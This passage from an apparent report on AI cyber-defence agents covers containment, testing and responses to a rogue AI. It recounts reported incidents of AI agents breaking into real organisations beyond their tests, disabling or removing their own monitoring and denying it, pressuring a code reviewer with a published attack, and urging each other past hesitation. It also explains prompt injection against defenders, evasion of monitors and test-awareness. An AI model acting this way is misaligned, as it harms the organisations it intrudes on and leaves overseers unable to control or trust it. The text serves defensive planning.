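CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update of July 2024 after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers it had already crashed. A company should therefore test its rollback, the procedure for returning a machine to its last working state, on machines that the defender has broken. A rollback that needs the sensor (the defender's software on each machine) to be running will not work if the sensor is crashing the computer.

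Another security company, Symantec, had set a precedent for doing better. Its faulty update in 2007, which Representative Eric Swalwell described at the hearing, also crashed Windows computers. Symantec responded by adding a way to restore computers automatically, releasing updates gradually and moving code out of the kernel.

Rollback takes time and storage, because the defender has to save a copy of whatever it is about to change. A two-minute delay matters little before installing a patch but a lot before cutting off ransomware that is already spreading. The defender can skip the copy when it disconnects a laptop, which is easy to reverse without one. Undoing a patch reopens the flaw it closed, so the company may need to disconnect the machine until it has a better patch. If the defender has no way to undo an action, such as erasing a disk, it should get a person's approval first, however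 sure it is.

When a defender keeps making mistakes, someone has to be able to stop it. Welchia spread from machine to machine with no central list of where it had gone, so network owners had to find and clean the copies themselves. Weaver and Ellis instead recommend patch-management systems, which update only the machines their owners have enrolled. These systems also let the owner halt an update from one place.

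The stop control has to be outside the defender's reach. It should use an account that the defender cannot change, and a separate connection in case the defender has cut off the main network. The small model that locked itself out of its own machine would also have locked out a company whose only stop control was on that machine. The control should remove the defender's access, for instance by cancelling its accounts, rather than tell it to stop.

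An intruder could also use an easy stop control. Meyers told the hearing that attackers who get into a computer try to disable its security tools, and gave this as one reason the sensor needs kernel access. A company could require two people to stop the defender, but finding the second person may take several minutes. The company also has to decide what protects the network while the defender is off. A few fixed rules could keep isolating obviously infected laptops while staff investigate.

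Staff should practise using the control that stops the defender, and time themselves. If they need 15 minutes, a defender that can isolate 20 laptops an hour can wrongly isolate about five in that time, and one that can isolate a laptop every second can wrongly isolate 900.

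## Checking whether the defender could turn harmful

A cap of 20 laptops an hour limits the damage from a mistake. It helps less if an attacker has taken over the defender and picks the security team's 20 laptops, and not at all if the defender removes the cap. Before deploying a defender, an organisation therefore has to check whether it goes beyond its instructions and whether an attacker could give it new instructions.

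### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations. The company found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

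In each case, the model had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's computers as part of a hacking test. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the internet open.

| Model | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and several hundred rows of its data | The model carried on after recognising the company as real, and in at least one run deleted a user's account |
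| Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database | The public software library removed the package after about an hour |
| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | An outsider's machine and one person's private details | The model used up its allowance of tokens, having tried eight times to abandon the task |

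The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach first had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic initially blamed the faulty setup more than the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In its fuller assessment in September, it withdrew that confident account of what the models believed. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding work, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

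Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. That is reassuring about an agent that isolates laptops, but much less so about a flaw-finder or an automated penetration tester, because attacking is part of the job and the organisation may have chosen a version with fewer safeguards. The behaviour can also happen without a faulty setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

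An agent can cause a similar incident without being told to hack. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data, including parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information, or that it had deleted anything.

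OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the notice by email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government ordered a review of its own readiness, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

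The agent did little damage, but neither its owner nor its victim noticed it for weeks. An organisation that runs a defender needs somebody to read the defender's logs as it works, since a victim may never complain.

An AI can do harm without breaking into any system. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed code change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. A company that uses an AI to find flaws and send patches to open-source projects should therefore control what the AI can publish as well as what it can access.

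### How much clear limits help

None of the four Claude tests specified which systems were off limits. To see whether this mattered, Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with extra information and recorded what the model did to the real company's website.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to get past a login | Left the site alone |
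|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Telling the model that it lacked permission made a large difference, but telling it that the company was real made no clear difference because it had already inferred this. Stating the limits takes almost no effort, so every organisation should do it. However, the percentages are consistent with only 48 replays of each version, and even with no attacks in 48 replays, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

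Mythos 5 was also less responsive to signs that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic added such signs, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Written limits therefore need to be backed by accounts that lack permission to do what the instructions forbid.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The defender must also be unable to alter its own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases inside OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent repairing a test system disabled automatic alerts to the security team because it treated an unrelated instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress them. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitor from a program it was moving. When the user asked, the agent denied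 doing so.

OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, and its systems didn't automatically stop either agent, according to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026). OpenAI had also seen several agents start new programs with monitoring switched off. It has since told its automatic reviewer to block such attempts, and it plans to shut down any type of work that lacks adequate monitoring.

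OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet for the agents' behavior. The agents may have pursued their tasks too hard, which the company calls "benign" over-persistence, or the models may have a specific tendency to evade monitoring. The alerts fail to arrive in either case, but clearer instructions could correct an agent that misjudges what a task allows. They would do little to stop one that tends to evade monitoring.

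A security agent may have to configure alarms every day, whereas a programming assistant seldom has a good reason to touch them. The organisation should therefore monitor the defender from a separate system that the defender does not administer, just as it keeps the stop control out of the defender's reach.

### Whether the danger grows with capability

Stronger models do not always break out of their limits more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

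Capability alone doesn't determine how often a model misbehaves; training also matters. Mythos 5.2 is newer and more capable than Mythos 5, but it misbehaved about a thirteenth as often. Anthropic found that more alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, reduced biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

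A single rate can still mislead a buyer, because the same model may do well in one test and badly in another. Anthropic also placed newer models in the real incidents just before the harmful step and recorded whether they took it. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model's incident.

The rate also leaves out how much harm each failure does. Mythos 5.2 would be as dangerous as Mythos 5 if each of its failures did 12.6 times as much damage. That is plausible, because a more skilled model can complete an intrusion where a less skilled one fails, as newer OpenAI models did compared with older ones on AISI's hardened network.

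A stronger model may also be harder to catch. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model violated restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra models could sometimes evade the monitors that read their reasoning when testers instructed them to. Better training seems to be making failures rarer, while greater capability makes the remaining ones more harmful and harder to notice. Nobody has measured both effects in a single defender, so it is unclear which is larger. An organisation should not assume that the newest model is the riskiest choice or that a low failure rate makes wide permissions safe.

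### How an attacker can turn the defender

One of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package was a defensive tool, a security company's scanner that routinely installed new software to check it for malicious code. The package stole the company's passwords and gave the model a way into more of the company's systems. The scanner had to handle dangerous material to do its job, and it held valuable passwords.

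An AI defender has the same problem with text, because the emails, files and logs it must read can contain prompt injections. An intruder can even get one into a log by typing it as a username. If a suspicious file contained a note saying that the file was safe, a human analyst would become more suspicious, but a language model may treat the file as safe.

Prompt injection can make a defender take harmful actions, such as disabling the account of the administrator who is fighting the attack. It can also make the defender ignore an attack, for example by disguising an intrusion as scheduled maintenance. Tight permissions limit the harm from unwanted actions but don't prevent missed attacks, because a defender with no power to change anything can still fail to raise the alarm.

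Published measurements suggest that a single attack now rarely fools a model, but repeated attempts often succeed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten, and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 per cent, so the model evidently resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried. These results are a year old, and newer models may resist better. But an attacker can send a company a hundred emails for almost nothing, so the single-attempt figure is a poor guide to the risk for a defender that reads them all.

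A supplier's own figures need particular care. In 2025, researchers broke twelve published defences, most of which had originally looked nearly perfect because their developers had not tried attacks adapted to them.

One way to contain the problem is to split the defender into two programs. The first has no tools. It reads the attacker's text and can answer only in a fixed format, such as a score from 0 to 10 for how suspicious a message is. The second program decides what to do without ever seeing the text. An attacker may still trick the first program into giving a low score, but can no longer use it to pass the second an order to disable an account. The company can reduce the remaining danger by using evidence that the attacker can't write, such as the network equipment's count of how many machines a laptop has contacted.

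### Why broad permissions attract attackers

If a defender can control all 5,000 of a company's laptops, an attacker who takes over the defender controls them all without having to break into each one. The takeover is also harder to notice, because disconnecting machines and disabling accounts are part of the defender's normal work.

If a defender controls 5,000 laptops, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking it over, and a takeover would cost $2,000 per laptop, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Limiting the defender to the 500 laptops in one department cuts this to $10,000. The saving is probably larger, because an attacker has less reason to put effort into taking over a defender that controls less. Ten such defenders could cover all 5,000 laptops, but they would be little safer than a single defender if an attacker could take over all ten with the same password or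 deceptive message.

The company can also restrict the types of action an account can take. If the account can isolate any laptop but can't read files, change passwords or install software, an attacker could use it to disrupt work but not to steal data.

### What a test shows when the model suspects one

A good result is hard to interpret if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

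The model may have considered the possibility without being convinced, and neither figure shows that suspicion changed its behaviour. But suspicion could still make the average failure rate misleading. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 3.1 per cent overall. If it always behaves well when suspicious, all of its failures come from the other 4 per cent, and it misbehaves in 78 per cent of the runs it takes for real. This is the worst case consistent with those numbers. Nothing suggests that it is true of Mythos 5.2, but the average alone does not rule it out.

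Testers can look at the unsuspecting runs separately, but there may be few of them. A thousand runs would contain only 40, and even if all 40 were clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. Testers also have to rely on what the model writes. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI looks for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. It counts this reasoning only where the model puts it in words, and treats it as more serious when the model acts on it in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

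A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real network, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

Repeating ordinary tasks is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 4 per cent chance of showing even one, while a defender that investigates 1,000 alerts a day would produce one every three or four weeks. A tester learns more by deliberately giving the model an opportunity to do harm. Most of the 141,006 runs probably gave it no comparable opportunity, whereas Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69 per cent of the replays with no added information.

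But testers mostly create opportunities for harm that they have already thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and they gave no warning of the intrusions. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored a perfect 0.0 per cent on a test that tempted it to cheat under conditions resembling those before the Hugging Face intrusion. A defender ought to pass a test based on a known disaster, but passing is weaker evidence that it would avoid a different one.

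Some failures appear only once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

Tests are therefore better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. They can also compare two models under the same conditions, provided that neither recognises the test more often than the other. They are most dependable when they check the limits on what the model can do. For example, if the defender's account cannot open the payroll database, the model cannot use that account to open it, even when it thinks nobody is watching.

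### Teams of defending agents

Many defenders are teams of AI agents, where one sorts alerts, another investigates and another acts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why such teams can behave less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

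In a defensive team, the investigator might assume that the agent that acts will check whether surgeons are using a server, while the agent that acts assumes that the investigator already has. Each does its own part, but neither checks, and the server goes down. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, letting the agents discuss their work or criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. The study did not cover network defence, but these remedies require little enough effort to be worth trying there.

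The OpenAI cases suggest that a safety lead also needs the power to refuse. In one, according to Zorz, a subordinate agent warned against silencing the alerts, then carried out the order when the agent in charge changed its decision. In the other, the requirement to keep the monitor weakened as one agent passed the job to another. A company should send the original limits to every agent, so that none relies on another agent's summary, and let the safety lead block an action until a person decides.

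A team also gives an attacker more agents to deceive. If five agents each have a 1 per cent chance of obeying a planted instruction, the chance that at least one does is nearly 5 per cent. The larger the team, the more important it is to keep the attacker's text away from the agents that can act.

### The checks before deployment

The first checks should be those that don't depend on the model's behaviour, because a fault in its permissions can make every later test dangerous. Anthropic's tests did real harm because nobody had confirmed they were cut off from the internet.

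1. Log in with the defender's accounts, without the AI, and try everything that should be impossible, such as reaching the internet, opening the payroll database or switching off the monitor. If anything works, correct the permissions before going further.
2. Give the defender tasks that it can't finish within its stated limits. It should stop and report the problem. Anthropic has added a test of this kind to its pre-release checks.
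3. Have testers plant instructions in emails, files and logs, and let them adapt after each failure. They should try both to trigger an action and to hide an attack.
4. Stage a harmful action by the defender and time how long it takes for somebody to notice and stop it.
5. Repeat the second, third and fourth checks with the whole team of agents, using the same hand-offs as in real work.
6. Let the defender watch real events without power to act, then give it power over a few machines. Compare its own reports with logs that it can't alter.

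The fourth check should cover the supplier's monitoring as well as the organisation's. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that the service can miss problems. The service stops some kinds of connection automatically, only sends alerts for others and does not cover one kind. A harmful action may also be complete before the monitor flags it. The type of monitor matters too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the Claude intrusions, but that a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. A monitor should therefore judge the defender by its actions, whatever reasons it gives.

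The right response to a failed check depends on how the defender failed. Narrower permissions are enough if it did harm only because its account allowed too much, for example by reading a department's files when it needed only the login records. They are also enough if testers could make it take an action the job doesn't require. If testers could make it overlook an attack, changing permissions won't help, and the organisation needs a second detector that does not read the attacker's text.

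Switching to a weaker model is the better response if the strong one ignored limits it had clearly been given, or bypassed a control that was supposed to hold. The weaker model still has to pass the tests for the job. It also has to go through these same checks, because Mythos 5's record shows that an older model can be worse. A different model of similar strength may also work.

The organisation should not deploy the defender if it tampered with its monitoring or gave a false account of what it had done, and could do the same in real work without anyone noticing. It should also not deploy the defender if a hijacked one could do more damage than the attacks it is meant to stop, and narrower permissions would leave it unable to do the job. Without the defender, the organisation still has fixed rules, ordinary security measures and human analysts.

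A single failure in thousands of test runs is enough reason to take away a defender's ability to erase servers, but it need not rule out a defender that can only isolate laptops, since the worst result might be a morning of lost work.

### A strong model with few permissions, or a weak one with many

Security specialists have good reasons for preferring either a strong model with narrow permissions or a weak model with broader ones. A strong model makes better judgements and may be harder to deceive, and the organisation can check its permissions directly. Zheng and colleagues' separation of capability from permission supports this choice, but the NCSC's warning that agents can find weaknesses in their own controls counts against it. A weak model may be unable to get round its limits, so it seems safer to give it broader permissions.

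The disagreement depends mostly on how likely the limits are to fail. Suppose a weak defender with many permissions has a 4 per cent chance each year of being hijacked, and a hijacking would cause $5 million of damage. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year. A strong defender can do almost no damage within its limits but $20 million of damage if it gets past them. The strong defender is safer only if its chance of getting past them is below 1 per cent a year.

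No organisation can measure a chance that small with much confidence. The Claude intrusions are a reason not to assume it is tiny, since the earliest was in January 2026 and Anthropic did not discover the open connection until July. The models needed no skill to get out, and a weak model would have had the same connection, although it could have done less with it.

A weak model protects an organisation from harm the defender starts itself, but hardly protects it from someone who hijacks the defender. If the defender's account can disable every user, an attacker who controls the account can do so without relying on the model's hacking skills. Narrow permissions protect against both dangers, as long as neither the model nor the attacker can get around them. Ordinary criminals can already attempt hijacking, so a weak model with broad permissions is usually a worse choice than a capable model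 with narrow ones.

For most jobs, an organisation can use a strong agent that looks for flaws in an isolated copy of the software and a simple containment agent on the live network, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Somebody has to check that the copy is isolated. The containment agent may need to reach every laptop, but it only needs the power to disconnect a laptop for a few hours.

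## Using AI to stop an AI that has escaped control

A company's containment agent can cut off an infected laptop because the company owns the laptop and controls the network. A rogue AI could be running on other people's computers in several countries and moving to new ones while defenders work. No publicly known AI has spread that far. In the nearest real case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that had left their test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

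### How the Hugging Face intrusion ended

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Agents that got stuck on their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some concluded that Hugging Face might hold useful material about the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

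Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff trace to the hacking test. They let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the server that the agents had compromised offline. |
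| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations. |
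| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the research model. |

OpenAI could have ended the test on 27 June, more than three weeks before it did. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the company had not yet understood what this meant for containment. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

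*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions by the agents in four and a half days, or an average of one every 22 seconds. Most of the actions failed, but the agents still got from one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They read five customer datasets that seemed to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

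Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that the alert failed to get the staff's attention, and that Hugging Face's defences had blocked related attempts for days without anyone reacting. The break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This probably helps more than a smarter detector would.

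Hugging Face's staff then wanted AI to help them work out what the agents had done. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The analysis involved submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen passwords were sent outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme for vetted defenders.

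Hugging Face removed the intruder mostly by ordinary methods. It closed the way in, replaced passwords and keys, and rebuilt the compromised machines. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, explains on the SANS website that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell leftover test code from real malware. Rebuilding was safer than trusting a person's or an AI's analysis of which machines were clean.

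OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with stopping the intrusion, but this is only part of the explanation because the attack was already fading. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July, many of the attacking agents' test runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator they identified, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply. An AI with no time limit might have continued the attack.

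The case is good evidence that a defender can analyse an attack with a model weaker than the attacker's, and clean up without a hacking AI of its own. It is much weaker evidence about a rogue AI that is trying to survive, because OpenAI was running the models on its own computers and could end the test, and Hugging Face owned the machines it had to clean. The agents were also fairly cautious. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini's readers that the agents only simulated the destructive commands they issued to the company's cloud systems.

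### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a far worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks for responses that the United States could carry out quickly and alone, and two of them use AI.

Digital vermin would be programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would follow the rogue AI from system to system and remove it. Vermeer lists the minimum properties each would need.

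| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Enough hacking skill to enter new systems and stay there | The same |
| Contest | The ability to change itself enough to live in new systems and compete with the rogue AI | The ability to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power |
| Control | Ideally, a switch that lets people halt it afterwards | It must stay under human control, or reliably want what people want |

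Vermeer thinks the hacking skill would be available, because the rogue AI would presumably have it already. But the rogue AI might lock its pursuers out by closing the openings it had used, as the Welchia worm tried to do in 2003. He treats the vermin's off switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermin can slow a rogue AI without recognising it, but this also makes them destructive. Suppose a hospital computer divides its time equally among its programs. If it runs only the hospital's own program and the rogue AI, each gets half. After eight vermin arrive, each gets a tenth, so both run at a fifth of their former speed. To spare the hospital's program, the vermin would have to tell it apart from the rogue AI, and a program that could do that might as well shut the rogue AI down. The rogue AI could also regain some of its share by starting more copies of itself.

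A hunter/killer AI is the more promising of the two ideas because it would do less harm to bystanders if it worked, but people would also have more reason to fear it.

### Whether a defender free enough to win can stay under control

Vermeer doubts that a hunter/killer AI could both beat a rogue AI and remain under human control. The rogue AI does whatever works, without waiting for permission, while guardrails on the hunter, such as a second AI that checks its actions, might slow it down or block the moves it needs.

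How serious the conflict is depends on the type of control. Approving each of the hunter's actions would be far too slow against an opponent that acts every 22 seconds on average, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. Limiting the hunter to a list of computers need not slow it down on those computers, but it leaves the rogue AI safe from the hunter everywhere else.

A hunter could use an administrator's account on computers whose owners have agreed to let it in, so it would need little skill at breaking into systems. The owner could limit what the account can do and cancel it from outside. Vermeer's doubt is much weaker for these computers. It is strongest for computers whose owners have not agreed or cannot be found, because there the hunter would need an attacker's skill, very wide reach and freedom to act, all at once. Vermeer classes both of his proposals as tools, meaning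 narrow AI with little or no ability to pursue goals by itself. It is hard to see how such a tool could break into unfamiliar systems and outwit an adapting opponent.

OpenAI's investigation supports the doubt in two ways. The first concerns persistence, which a hunter would need and which OpenAI had trained into its research model. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These were 22 per cent of the tasks, but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with each other while looking for ways to cheat. When agents could not succeed by permitted means, they kept going by other means. "Remove every copy of the rogue AI" could easily be a task of this kind, because a hunter can never be sure it has found the last copy and always has a reason to break into one more computer.

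The agents also took on one another's goals. One hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, and another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An AI hunting a rogue AI would have to read files and messages its target had written, and the target could plant orders in them.

Some evidence, though, suggests that a strong model can be made much more restrained without retraining. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. But a defensive AI would have to stay restrained while defeating an unrestrained opponent, which is a harder test than the one OpenAI ran.

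### What whole data centres would add

Vermeer tempers his doubt by pointing out that a rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices and get past their defences, while governments could give a hunter AI entire data centres. If capability depends on computing power, this advantage might make up for the hunter's guardrails.

A simple model shows how much it could matter. Suppose there are *N* copies of the rogue AI, each makes one more copy a day, and the hunter then removes a share *r* of them all. After *d* days, the expected number of copies is

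*N* × [2(1 − *r*)]<sup>*d*</sup>.

If the hostile AI's copies double each day, their number falls only if the hunter removes more than half of them daily. Starting from 10,000 copies, there are about 17,700 after six days if the hunter removes 45 per cent a day, and probably none if it removes 90 per cent. Extra data centres would decide the outcome if they raised the hunter's removal rate from 45 to 90 per cent.

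A defensive AI's advantage in computing power stops helping once the only remaining copies of the hostile AI are ones it cannot reach. If 1 per cent of 10,000 original copies are on backup disks in a cupboard, or on a network that has blocked the defensive AI, 100 copies survive, and any of them could start spreading again.

A rogue AI may not have to scavenge for computing power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, and a rogue AI with stolen passwords could rent space in a commercial data centre. An attack may not take much computing power either, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network for a median cost of $168.

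The best argument for Vermeer's counterweight is that a frontier model is far too large to run on an ordinary laptop or router. A rogue AI of that size could run on relatively few machines, many of them in data centres whose owners could look for it. But if those machines are few and known, their owners may be able to switch the AI off themselves, which removes much of the need for a hunter AI.

### Options that need a weaker defender, or none

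Vermeer excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, from his comparison because they lack global reach. He still thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. Each option depends on an assumption about how far the AI has spread.

| Option | AI that defenders need | What it assumes about the spread |
|---|---|---|
| End the AI's runs and close its accounts | None | The AI runs on computers whose owner is known and willing to act |
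| Cut power or network links | None | Every copy is in a building that somebody has identified |
| Segment networks | None, or a simple monitor | The AI has not yet crossed the barriers and has no password for the other side |
| Track computing power | A detector of unusual use | The AI needs large groups of chips, and somebody keeps records of them |
| Shut down the internet | None | The AI is in many countries but needs the internet to spread or coordinate |
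| Send a hunter/killer AI | A very strong one | The AI is on computers that nobody else can clean but the hunter can enter |

**Ending runs and closing accounts** is the least demanding option, but OpenAI's experience suggests that it is harder than it sounds, even for a company looking for its own model on its own computers. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used to communicate. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but it found another version on 29 July.

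Cutting a building's power stops an AI running there, however capable it is, but also shuts down everything else in the building. Cutting the network link does less harm because the machines keep working and preserve evidence, but the AI also keeps running on them. Neither method stops a copy that has already left. Somebody also has to check the backups before turning the power on again, because restoring them could bring the AI back.

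**Segmentation** divides a network into parts with barriers between them, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Owners have to build the barriers in advance, and the barriers are of little use if the intruder can find the keys to them in the part it already occupies. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a case where such limits partly succeeded. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of passwords and keys, but the agents still opened one file-like object that contained 136 keys.

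**Tracking computing power** would mean recording who has enough advanced chips to run a frontier model and investigating any use the owner can't explain. It could reveal copies that other methods miss. It works best against a large model in big data centres and poorly against a small one spread over many ordinary machines. It also covers only the countries and companies that take part. The version that OpenAI overlooked for six days was handling little traffic, which suggests a quiet copy could also escape a search for unusual activity.

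**Shutting down the internet** is the first of these options that could slow an AI already present in many countries. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that routes traffic, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections. The name system may be the easiest target for the United States, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are headquartered there. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes.

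Any of the three would cause enormous harm to people who depend on the internet, and would contain the AI without removing it. Each would also hinder a hunter, whose data centres are useful only if it can reach the infected machines. Vermeer therefore suggests sending the hunter first and cutting connections afterwards.

His last resort is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. But buildings would shield many computers, the damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. He concludes that this may not be a viable option.

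The cheap options work only early, while the escaped AI is still on a few known computers. By the time a hunter/killer AI would be worth its risks, it may be that nobody can build one that is both capable enough and safe enough. A government or company with limited money therefore has more to gain from detecting an escape a week sooner than from a more capable hunter/killer AI.

### Attribution and emergency stops

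Defenders may not know at first that they are fighting a rogue AI. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. For example, retaliating against China would make it harder to get China's help in switching off infected data centres.

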